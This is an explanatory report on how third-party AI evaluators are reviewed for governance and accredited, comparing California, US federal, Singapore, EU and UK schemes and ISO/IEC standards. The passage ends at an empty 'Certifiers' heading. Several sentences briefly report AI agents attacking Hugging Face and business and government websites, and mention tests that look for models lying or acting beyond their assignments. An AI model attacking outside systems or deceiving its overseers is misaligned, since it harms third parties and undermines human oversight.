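# Governance reviews of third-party AI evaluators before accreditation

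## What a governance review is and why evaluators may need one

A governance review examines how an *evaluator* is run: who owns it, who pays it, who can change its reports, how it keeps records, and how it protects the confidential material that AI companies give it. An evaluator is an outside organisation that either tests a company's AI system or audits the company's safety practices. The company that built the system is the *assessed developer*. The review is normally one part of *accreditation*, in which an independent *accrediting body* formally finds that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work.

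Outside evaluation of AI is a young practice. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out at an October 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust and in what areas. Two years later, several US states had passed laws on evaluators and the largest AI companies had agreed to hire them, but most of that framework was still missing.

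### What evaluators do

A *capability test* measures what a system can do. An evaluator might give a model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves. A *safeguard test* checks whether the developer's protections hold. Developers often train a system to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, so the tester poses as a malicious user and tries to get that help. An *audit of a developer's practices* examines the company. The auditor might read security logs and interview engineers to find out whether the company restricts who can copy its unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes tests that look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned.

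Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests of single models are not enough on their own. They say risk comes from how software, computing hardware and company decisions interact, and that a model can do harm inside the company that built it even if the public never gets access.

Some of these kinds of work require much more trust from the reader than others. If an evaluator tests a public model and publishes its questions, a rival can run them again. But outsiders cannot repeat an interview with a developer's security staff, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details should stay confidential. Readers of such an audit therefore have little to rely on except the evaluator's word. The same is largely true of tests of unreleased models.

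### The chain of checks

Somebody therefore has to check the evaluator. An evaluator cannot credibly vouch for its own staff, methods or official status, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Usually, an evaluator assesses the developer, an accrediting body assesses the evaluator, and a government oversees the accrediting body. In some fields, accrediting bodies from different countries provide this oversight by inspecting one another.

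Most American proposals copy the system for overseeing company audits, which the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) presents as a model. An accounting firm audits a listed company's books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firm's work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an evaluator's accreditation.

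The accrediting body can be a nongovernmental organization. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert peer review, published criteria, repeat assessments and formal appeals. They also see reasons to keep such a body somewhat independent of government, because political shifts and government salary caps could hurt its work.

### What each kind of official standing checks

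Laws and press releases use at least five words for official standing in this field, and the amount of checking behind them differs widely.

| Term | Object of the check | What the status tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An evaluator's competence and impartiality | An independent body found the evaluator fit for a defined kind of work (its *scope of accreditation*), and for no other |
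| Certification | A product, a person or a management system | The thing or person met set requirements |
| Registration | Sometimes only that the applicant sent in its details | The evaluator appears on an official list |
| Designation | Whatever criteria a public authority has set | The authority has named the evaluator for a role under a law or programme |
| Licensing | The conditions for a permission | The evaluator holds the permission, and the authority can usually withdraw it |

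Under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), assessors are accredited and agents are certified. Sensiba (2026), a US accounting firm, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched the standard, had first given Sensiba provisional accreditation and then watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. AIUC also runs the technical tests on the agents, although Kalkar and colleagues advise that a body that decides who may evaluate should not conduct evaluations.

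Designation can change the legal effect of an evaluator's work without changing the work itself. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched an assessment for high-risk biometric AI while it was still seeking designation as a *notified body*, the EU's term for an organisation that may carry out legally required assessments. Until BSI is designated, customers get help preparing for the formal assessment but no regulatory certificate, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

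California has passed one law for a registry of AI auditors and another for designating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), the name that several US laws and bills give to evaluators approved by a public authority. An analysis for the California State Assembly described IVOs under an earlier draft as "effectively super-auditors" whom the state would pick from the qualified auditors.

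Labels such as "license," "accredited" and "registered" don't reliably show who reviewed what, so anyone relying on one has to find out. A bill in Ohio offers evaluators a voluntary "license." According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, the American healthcare body URAC "accredits" companies that develop health AI and hospitals that use it, neither of which are evaluators. Accounting firms that "register" with the PCAOB are subject to inspections.

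### Why technical skill is not enough

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the standard example from accounting, Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the US energy company whose collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its staff were competent accountants, but it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Whatever the partners' motives, a list of the firm's income by client and type of service would have revealed the conflict of interest, which a test of its accounting skills would have missed.

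So far, the evidence shows only that AI evaluators are under pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind the registry law, has heard much the same from evaluators who want developers "to let us back in", and that she asked what they avoid saying as a result. Neither account identifies a report that an evaluator softened.

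Evaluators can also have ties to AI companies that a list of fees would miss. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A supplier relationship raises a similar question. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes that Scale AI's main business is providing training data for AI. Its researchers may have been entirely capable of the work, but a test of skill cannot show whether a data supplier can report freely on companies that might buy from it.

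An evaluator's independence depends on control over its work as well as on money. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests and keep the work going over time.

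Adan and colleagues' main example is a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no case of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove Kenya could not have repeated the test alone. They also coded twelve African evaluation projects from published documents, and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources behind it never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, but the distinction between designing a test and controlling its resources is useful because a reviewer who sees expert staff and a credited report can easily assume that the experts were in charge.

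### Competence, validity and governance

A full accreditation review has to settle three separate matters. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator tests whether a model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

- **Competence:** do the evaluator's staff know enough virology, and enough about AI models, to run the test properly?
- **Method validity:** does a high score on the test mean that the model would help a real amateur in a real laboratory?
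- **Governance:** if the score is alarming, can the developer get the alarming paragraph taken out, or can the evaluator's owners lose money by printing it?

A good answer on one point is weak evidence about the others. Kalkar and colleagues stress that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion drawn from it. To check that evaluators apply methods competently, they suggest using proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, and mixing some into routine work so that staff do not know which cases are real. To check that the methods are valid, they want research bodies to study what each one can and cannot show.

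Validity is the weakest area. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results about settings other than the test's own. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that designation should begin with what a reviewer can verify now, including expertise and documented quality management, and add validated methods as they appear.

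Starting on governance early is practical because a reviewer can read a contract and see who may edit the report, whatever the state of evaluation science. But an honest, well-run evaluator can still publish a number that means very little, and an accreditation mark may lead the public to believe that number. The accrediting body therefore has to list the methods it examined in the scope of accreditation.

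Objections to accreditation predate the current laws. In 2024 NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, considered the case for certifying AI auditors and warned that strict or concentrated credentialing could limit the supply of evaluators. It suggested that openness about audit methods and goals might be the most important check on quality. Some commenters also doubted formal independence rules, since auditors can follow every rule and still be influenced by whoever pays them.

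The supply problem seems manageable if accrediting bodies fit their demands to the applicant's size. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of requiring it to have a compliance department. The doubt about formal independence is harder to answer, because a review that only checked written policies would probably have passed Arthur Andersen. Reviewers also need evidence of what an evaluator did when a client disliked a finding.

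Making a governance review compulsory for accreditation can lead evaluators to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do this when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Demand for outside evaluation rose quickly in the second half of 2026, after AI agents under test attacked business and government websites. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. In November, an expert panel proposed that California require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework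 is getting even stronger*, 2026). The panel also wants the state to license evaluators and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise.

US federal policy still relies on voluntary promises. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

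Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist. This is fair for evaluators of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems, but accreditation does exist for some narrower work. Sensiba, for example, is accredited for AIUC-1 and for auditing how companies manage their use of AI. The EU's AI Office has so far produced only a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. California has until 1 January 2028 to name its first IVOs, although the governor has told state agencies to move faster. The six companies in the White House agreement must choose their auditors a year before that deadline, with no list of accredited frontier evaluators to choose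 from.

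## What laws and public schemes ask of an applicant

Most of the rules an evaluator would have to satisfy are still unwritten. California has two new laws, but the state agency that will run them has until 2028 and 2029 to fill in the details. The main federal measure is still a bill. Singapore has published criteria for testing firms. The European Union has binding requirements for one group of evaluators and a voluntary code for another. An applicant to any of these schemes needs to know who decides, what it has to submit, how it has to be governed and what could end its status.

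### California's designation law (SB 813)

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after so many changes that older descriptions of the bill are unreliable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions. An early version would have had the Attorney General choose private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. A later version created a state AI commission. The legislature dropped all of these provisions, but the introduction to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission, even though the final text copied below it doesn't include one. An applicant should work from the "chaptered" text, California's term for a bill that has become law.

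Under that text, the Government Operations Agency decides which evaluators become IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

Applicants will have to submit evidence of their qualifications, answers to the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. They must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. This last duty is important for a governance review because it gives the agency grounds to demand contracts and accounts rather than accept a policy statement alone.

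The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and explain its metrics, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the company it assesses. An applicant is independent if it does not depend on that company for its operations or management and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It can submit contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies as supporting evidence.

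An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not if the payment or its size depends on the results. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a favorable report, though it can still hire a different IVO the next year if it dislikes the results.

An evaluator might earn most of its income from one developer at "market rates", give that developer no say in its management, and sign no contract that mentions results. Whether it would qualify depends on how the agency applies another part of the law, which requires an IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. The law allows the agency either to cap the share of income from one client or to accept a written policy. It has no explicit rule on non-cash support, such as the free computing credits that METR used in its Hugging Face inquiry. Market rates will also be hard to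 establish while so few organisations do this work.

The procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation must allow the agency to consider six matters, none of which ends a designation automatically: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses.

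Documentation and cybersecurity are on this list but not among the minimum criteria for designation. Unless the agency adds them, it could designate an evaluator without examining how the evaluator stores a developer's secrets, then suspend it after a leak. Checking both before designation would make more sense.

Once designated, an IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes any changes to its application information and any changes in governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. If an AI investor became the IVO's main funder a month after one report, the change might go unreported for eleven months. The agency can close this gap by using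 its own rules to require prompt notice of major changes.

An IVO is by definition an "AI auditor", someone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, but another clause allows an IVO to register without conducting audits of legal compliance. These provisions are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether organisations that test models but don't audit companies can apply. The criteria also refer to a system or model "in operation", so it is uncertain how much weight the agency would give to experience with unreleased models.

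The agency must convene working groups on the standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they would help write the rules for organisations that audit their employers. The agency must also report the groups' findings to the legislature and publish the final criteria, which provides some protection.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO to build or release a system in California. If a system causes harm and someone sues, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This is a much smaller benefit than the presumption of reasonable care in the early draft, so designation may bring evaluators little extra business.

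### California's registry (AB 1405)

AB 1405 became law on the same day but works quite differently. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. The Government Operations Agency runs this scheme too, and must have the registry on its website by that date.

An auditor registers by sending the agency specified information and paying an annual fee. The agency issues a registration number and publishes what the auditor sent. The official summary of the bill's final version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, describes no step in which the agency must verify the information before publishing it. After registration, members of the public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency may investigate alleged violations.

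If an auditor falsely declared that none of its staff had a financial interest in its clients, the state would publish the declaration, which might stay on the website for years before a client, an employee or a rival exposed it. The auditor must also display its registration number on all its advertising, where a customer could easily mistake it for a mark of approval. An accrediting body should therefore treat an applicant's registry entry as the applicant's own account of itself. Any record of complaints or removals would be more useful evidence.

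The rules of conduct are firmer than the admission process. A registered auditor may not:

- seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company during the audit;
- conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity;
- stop employees from engaging in protected whistleblowing, or retaliate against those who have done so.

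The auditor must also give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. If the statement were false, investigators would at least have a signed document to start from.

Some accounts of AB 1405 include fixed periods from earlier versions of the bill. One earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing any company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. It also required the agency to keep certain reports for as long as an auditor stayed enrolled, plus ten years. The official summary of the final law includes none of these periods, but it may omit details, so an auditor that plans to recruit from a client should check the statute for a waiting period.

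Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the board, which must investigate and report back. This arrangement saves accounting firms from answering to two sets of rules, but the board's expertise is in accountancy, and some complaints will depend on whether an AI test was sound.

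For other auditors, a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. After 2028, an auditor removed from the registry can no longer sell covered audits. SB 813 has no equivalent penalty, because an evaluator that loses its IVO designation can keep working without the title.

### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal licence for IVOs. It would require AI developers to use licensed IVOs if, over three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant and revoke the licences, with advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks.

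Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its methods for assessing a developer's safety practices, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The applicant would also name its proposed subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone who would carry out the assessments.

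Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than the test in SB 813, which concerns the company under assessment. For example, the federal test would take into account an evaluator's reliance on donations from investors in rivals of the company it assesses, even if the evaluator had no link to that company.

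A developer would hire the IVO and presumably pay it, which makes independence harder to judge. A successful IVO would get its income from the AI industry, possibly from two or three companies. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether assessment fees count against independence or whether only other ties do, such as shares, gifts and consulting work. The bill leaves this to regulations, which would be due 180 days after enactment.

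Those regulations would require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they generate revenue. They would also require a "self-audit" of personnel and leadership to ensure enough independence from the industry. The bill does not define a self-audit. If managers only fill in a questionnaire about themselves, it will mostly reveal conflicts they are willing to admit. A reviewer would need supporting records, such as employment histories and declarations of shareholdings.

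A privately held large developer would have to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, but the bill has no matching rule for IVOs. The Under Secretary could add one, and probably should, because an owner can influence an evaluator without appearing among its funders.

The rules on fees have a similar mismatch. The bill explicitly bans tying payment to results in a separate annual audit, in which a large developer hires a third party to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. This auditor needs no licence, but it and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The section on licensed IVOs has no such payment rule and again relies on future regulations about conflicts of interest.

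The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No honest applicant could meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because an evaluator can find a weakness and recommend a repair, but only the developer can make the repair.

#### Duties after licensing

Section 5 of the bill sets out the duties of a licensed IVO, and a reviewer could check in advance whether an applicant can meet them. The IVO would have to report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. A senior official of the IVO would sign each report, certifying that it is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days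 to submit a further report. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A small evaluator with excellent researchers could still miss the 72-hour limit if its only authorised signatory is on holiday or its board has to approve every outside communication.

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. Both the IVO and the developer would keep the full reports and supporting material for at least five years.

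#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
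- it has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

If a model that an IVO verified turns out to be unsafe, the IVO keeps its licence provided that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and the failure occurred because the developer did not act. This rewards evaluators for reporting problems in writing. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make reports longer and serious warnings harder to find.

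The federal bill gives the regulator less discretion than SB 813 does. Under SB 813, California's agency would weigh a cybersecurity lapse or poor records and decide how to respond. The federal bill makes revocation mandatory, and its last ground for revocation has no threshold of seriousness, so on a literal reading an IVO could lose its licence over one late report. The regulations would need to provide for lesser failures, or officials may avoid making findings at all.

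Revocation would matter more because the bill removes most other penalties. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The fines in section 5 apply only to developers.

There is a reasonable case for immunity, because a nonprofit with twenty staff could not pay for a disaster and might refuse the work without protection. But the threat of being sued helps make professionals careful, and immunity would remove that threat for an IVO that was merely negligent. The licensing review would have to make up for that lost deterrent.

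#### Status of the bill

None of this is law. Six House members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November his co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an outline of an updated version and promised the full text later (news release, Targeted News Service). A week later the text had still not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

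The two versions treat state law differently. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a ban on new substantive state obligations for AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. The November outline would keep state laws that are more protective and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's two laws place their duties mainly on auditors, so even the July version might not displace them.

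Other states are less certain to keep their own rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the July bill, lists Illinois's SB 315 and laws in California and New York among the frontier safety laws that the bill would override. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, and Ohio's HB 628 would create the voluntary "license" described earlier.

### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore's scheme is for commercial firms that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's technology regulator set up, decides which firms are accredited. A firm must offer testing as a service, not just sell a testing tool.

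The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* divides the assessment into two parts. In the technical part, assessors compare the testing services that a firm claims to offer with published guidelines, such as the regulator's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The company part covers:

- **good standing:** a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore;
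- **finances:** whether the firm is financially sustainable;
- **operations:** whether it has the capacity to do the work;
- **business scope:** whether it can really do what it says it does.

Conflicts of interest and independence are not on this list. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would face close scrutiny under the federal bill, but in Singapore a large, reliable client might help it show that its finances are sound. Financial health matters for impartiality, since a firm close to bankruptcy is easier to pressure, but assessing it is no substitute for asking where the money comes from.

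The lighter approach fits the programme's purpose of building up a supply of competent testers. The foundation charges no application or accreditation fees, and it may introduce accredited firms to potential customers. This makes the scheme attractive to small firms, and it also gives the foundation an interest in having plenty of accredited firms to recommend.

The foundation says its accreditation covers only a documented scope of testing and a defined set of risks. Accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and a test result does not cover later changes to the system.

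Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply again. The foundation's description gives no grounds for withdrawing it sooner. Yearly renewal is frequent enough to catch many changes in a firm's skills or finances, but the foundation would need another procedure if it discovered two months in that a firm's application was false. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026 and was still refining the scope of assessment with industry when it published the criteria.

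### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed governance requirements of any scheme here, but they apply only to notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. BSI hopes to become a notified body. Most frontier model evaluators do not do these assessments.

Each member state has a notifying authority that receives applications. The applicant describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it can handle. If it has a certificate from its national accreditation body, it submits that as evidence that it meets the requirements. Otherwise, it sends supporting documents. The European Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it doesn't, which gives applicants a reason to seek accreditation first.

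Article 31 of the Act contains the governance conditions. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. Independence from competitors guards against evaluators who might have reasons to be too harsh.

The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do other work that could compromise their judgment, particularly consultancy. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron would have broken this rule. The Act goes further here than SB 813, which does not specifically ban consulting.

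Article 31 also requires documented procedures to protect impartiality and confidentiality, suitable cybersecurity, and enough in-house expertise to judge the work of outside contractors. A notified body must carry liability insurance unless the member state takes on the liability. The FRONTIER Act bill would instead give IVOs immunity. Insurance also helps reviewers, because an insurer will usually want to examine how an organisation is run before covering it.

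If a notified body stops meeting the requirements or neglects its duties, the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status, depending on how serious the failure is. Restriction is useful because an evaluator that loses its only biometrics expert, for example, could stop biometric work and continue with the rest.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators in many cases. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk in question, experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. SB 813 uses very similar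 wording but leaves out financial dependence.

The developer, not a public body, decides whether an evaluator meets the code's criteria, so the company being tested judges its tester's qualifications and independence. If it searches early and finds no suitable evaluator, it can proceed without one but must account for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment. The code gives evaluators no status that could be withdrawn, so they can lose only clients. An accrediting body could help considerably by publishing a list of evaluators it has checked against these criteria.

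### The United Kingdom

The UK government has decided not to accredit AI assurance providers for now. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 concluded that the technical standards needed for accrediting firms were not mature enough. The government planned to work first towards certifying or registering individual professionals. As initial steps, a group of experts and industry bodies would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills these professionals need.

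Certifying individuals would leave most of a governance review undone, because an organisation's owners can still change a report written by a qualified and honest tester.

### The schemes compared

The table covers the schemes that have a text or published criteria for evaluators. The UK is absent because it has no accreditation scheme to compare.

| Scheme | Who decides | What the applicant submits | Main governance conditions | What can end its status |
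|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** (law; criteria due by 1 January 2028) | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, answers to the criteria, methods, documents for verification | Management of conflicts; no operational or management dependence on the assessed company; pay at market rates and never tied to results | Suspension or termination after the agency considers six matters, including misrepresentation, conflicts and cybersecurity lapses |
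| **California AB 1405** (law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029) | Government Operations Agency, with no required check before publication in the official summary | Specified information and an annual fee | No interests likely to impair independence; no job-seeking with the client during an audit; protection for whistleblowers | Removal from the registry for a violation |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** (bill, July 2026 text) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Assessment plan, subcontractors, staff qualifications | Proven independence from the AI industry; reports on funding; self-audit of staff and leaders | Mandatory revocation on any of six findings |
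| **Singapore AI Tester Accreditation Programme** (due to open in the third quarter of 2026) | AI Verify Foundation | Evidence of testing services and of the company's condition | Good standing, sustainable finances, operational capacity, accurate business scope; no listed independence criterion | Expiry after 12 months without renewal |
| **EU AI Act, notified bodies** (law) | National notifying authority; the Commission and other member states may object | Description of its assessments, plus an accreditation certificate or other evidence | Independence from the assessed company and its competitors; no conflicting consultancy; confidentiality, cybersecurity and insurance | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
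| **EU general-purpose AI code** (voluntary) | The developer that hires the evaluator | Whatever the developer requests | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer; information security | No formal status to lose |

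## Standards an applicant may be asked to meet

Laws on AI evaluators often leave key terms undefined. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent". According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. Other industries have spent decades turning such terms into requirements that a reviewer can check. Many of these requirements come from ISO and the IEC, two international organisations that publish voluntary standards, and others from the accounting profession.

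Each standard covers one kind of work, so a reviewer first has to find out what the applicant does. It is easier to start from what the client receives at the end than from what the applicant calls its work. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that "AI audit" can mean a check of a company's governance or a search for biased outcomes, which are very different jobs.

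| What the evaluator produces | Matching standard |
|---|---|
| A measurement, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model solves | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories |
| A judgment on whether a product or process meets stated requirements | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies |
| A certificate that a company has a proper system for managing its AI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 together with ISO/IEC 42006:2025 |
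| A certificate that a product, process or service meets set requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| A formal opinion, for outside readers, on a company's claims or conduct | ISAE 3000 or the AICPA attestation standards, with ISQM 1 or an equivalent for the firm |

### Laboratories and inspectors

Accrediting bodies use ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel. Under the standard, a laboratory must be a legal entity or a defined part of one, name the managers responsible for it, and show its place in any parent organisation. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, finances, contracts and staff, and show how it removes or reduces each risk it finds.

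The rules on records are especially useful for AI evaluation. A laboratory's records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original, and must show who did the work and when. If staff alter a record, they must keep both versions. For a capability test, the evaluator would need to save the exact model version, the instructions and tools the model had, the number of attempts and the scoring code. If a score of 40 per cent became 30 per cent after the developer saw the results, a reviewer should be able to find both figures, who changed the score and when.

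ISO/IEC 17025 does not require a laboratory to be outside the company whose products it tests. Manufacturers' own laboratories can gain accreditation, and an AI developer's internal test team could in principle do the same. The standard also sets no cap on income from one client and no general ban on consulting.

Accreditation does not require a laboratory to publish its results. The laboratory must treat what it learns as confidential unless the customer agrees otherwise, and must tell the customer in advance what it intends to make public. The ISO/IEC standards for inspectors and certifiers set the same default. An evaluator that wants to publish therefore has to secure that right in its contract, and a reviewer should read the contract instead of assuming that accreditation protects publication.

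Inspection relies more on judgment. An inspector examines a product, process or service and decides whether it meets requirements. ISO/IEC 17020 could suit an evaluator that checks internal records to see whether a developer's staff followed its *safety framework*, the company's written commitments on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It could also suit an evaluator that only reviews the developer's own test results. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, lists confirming a company's evaluations and adding independent methods as separate uses of outside assessors. An evaluator that only confirms results has not shown that it can produce its own, so laboratory accreditation would be a poor fit.

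The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies by independence:

- **Type A** bodies are independent of everyone with a stake in the inspected item.
- **Type B** bodies are separate units within a company and inspect only for that company.
- **Type C** bodies belong to an organisation that makes, supplies or uses such items, but may also inspect for others if they keep the duties apart.

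An outside evaluator of AI should be type A. A reviewer has to check the type on the accreditation certificate, because a developer's own inspectors could also be accredited to the same standard.

A Type A inspection body also may not have common owners, shared board appointees or contracts with a company that designs or supplies the inspected items if those links could influence the result. Inspection bodies of any type may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their findings, and they need insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities. Their records must show that inspectors followed the procedures and allow someone else to evaluate the inspection.

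ISO/IEC 17020 covers how to prove that a method works in less detail than the laboratory standard does. It also doesn't require someone other than the inspector to make the final decision, so an inspector who has spent six weeks with a developer's staff may make it. An accrediting body could reasonably add its own requirement for a second reviewer.

### Certifiers

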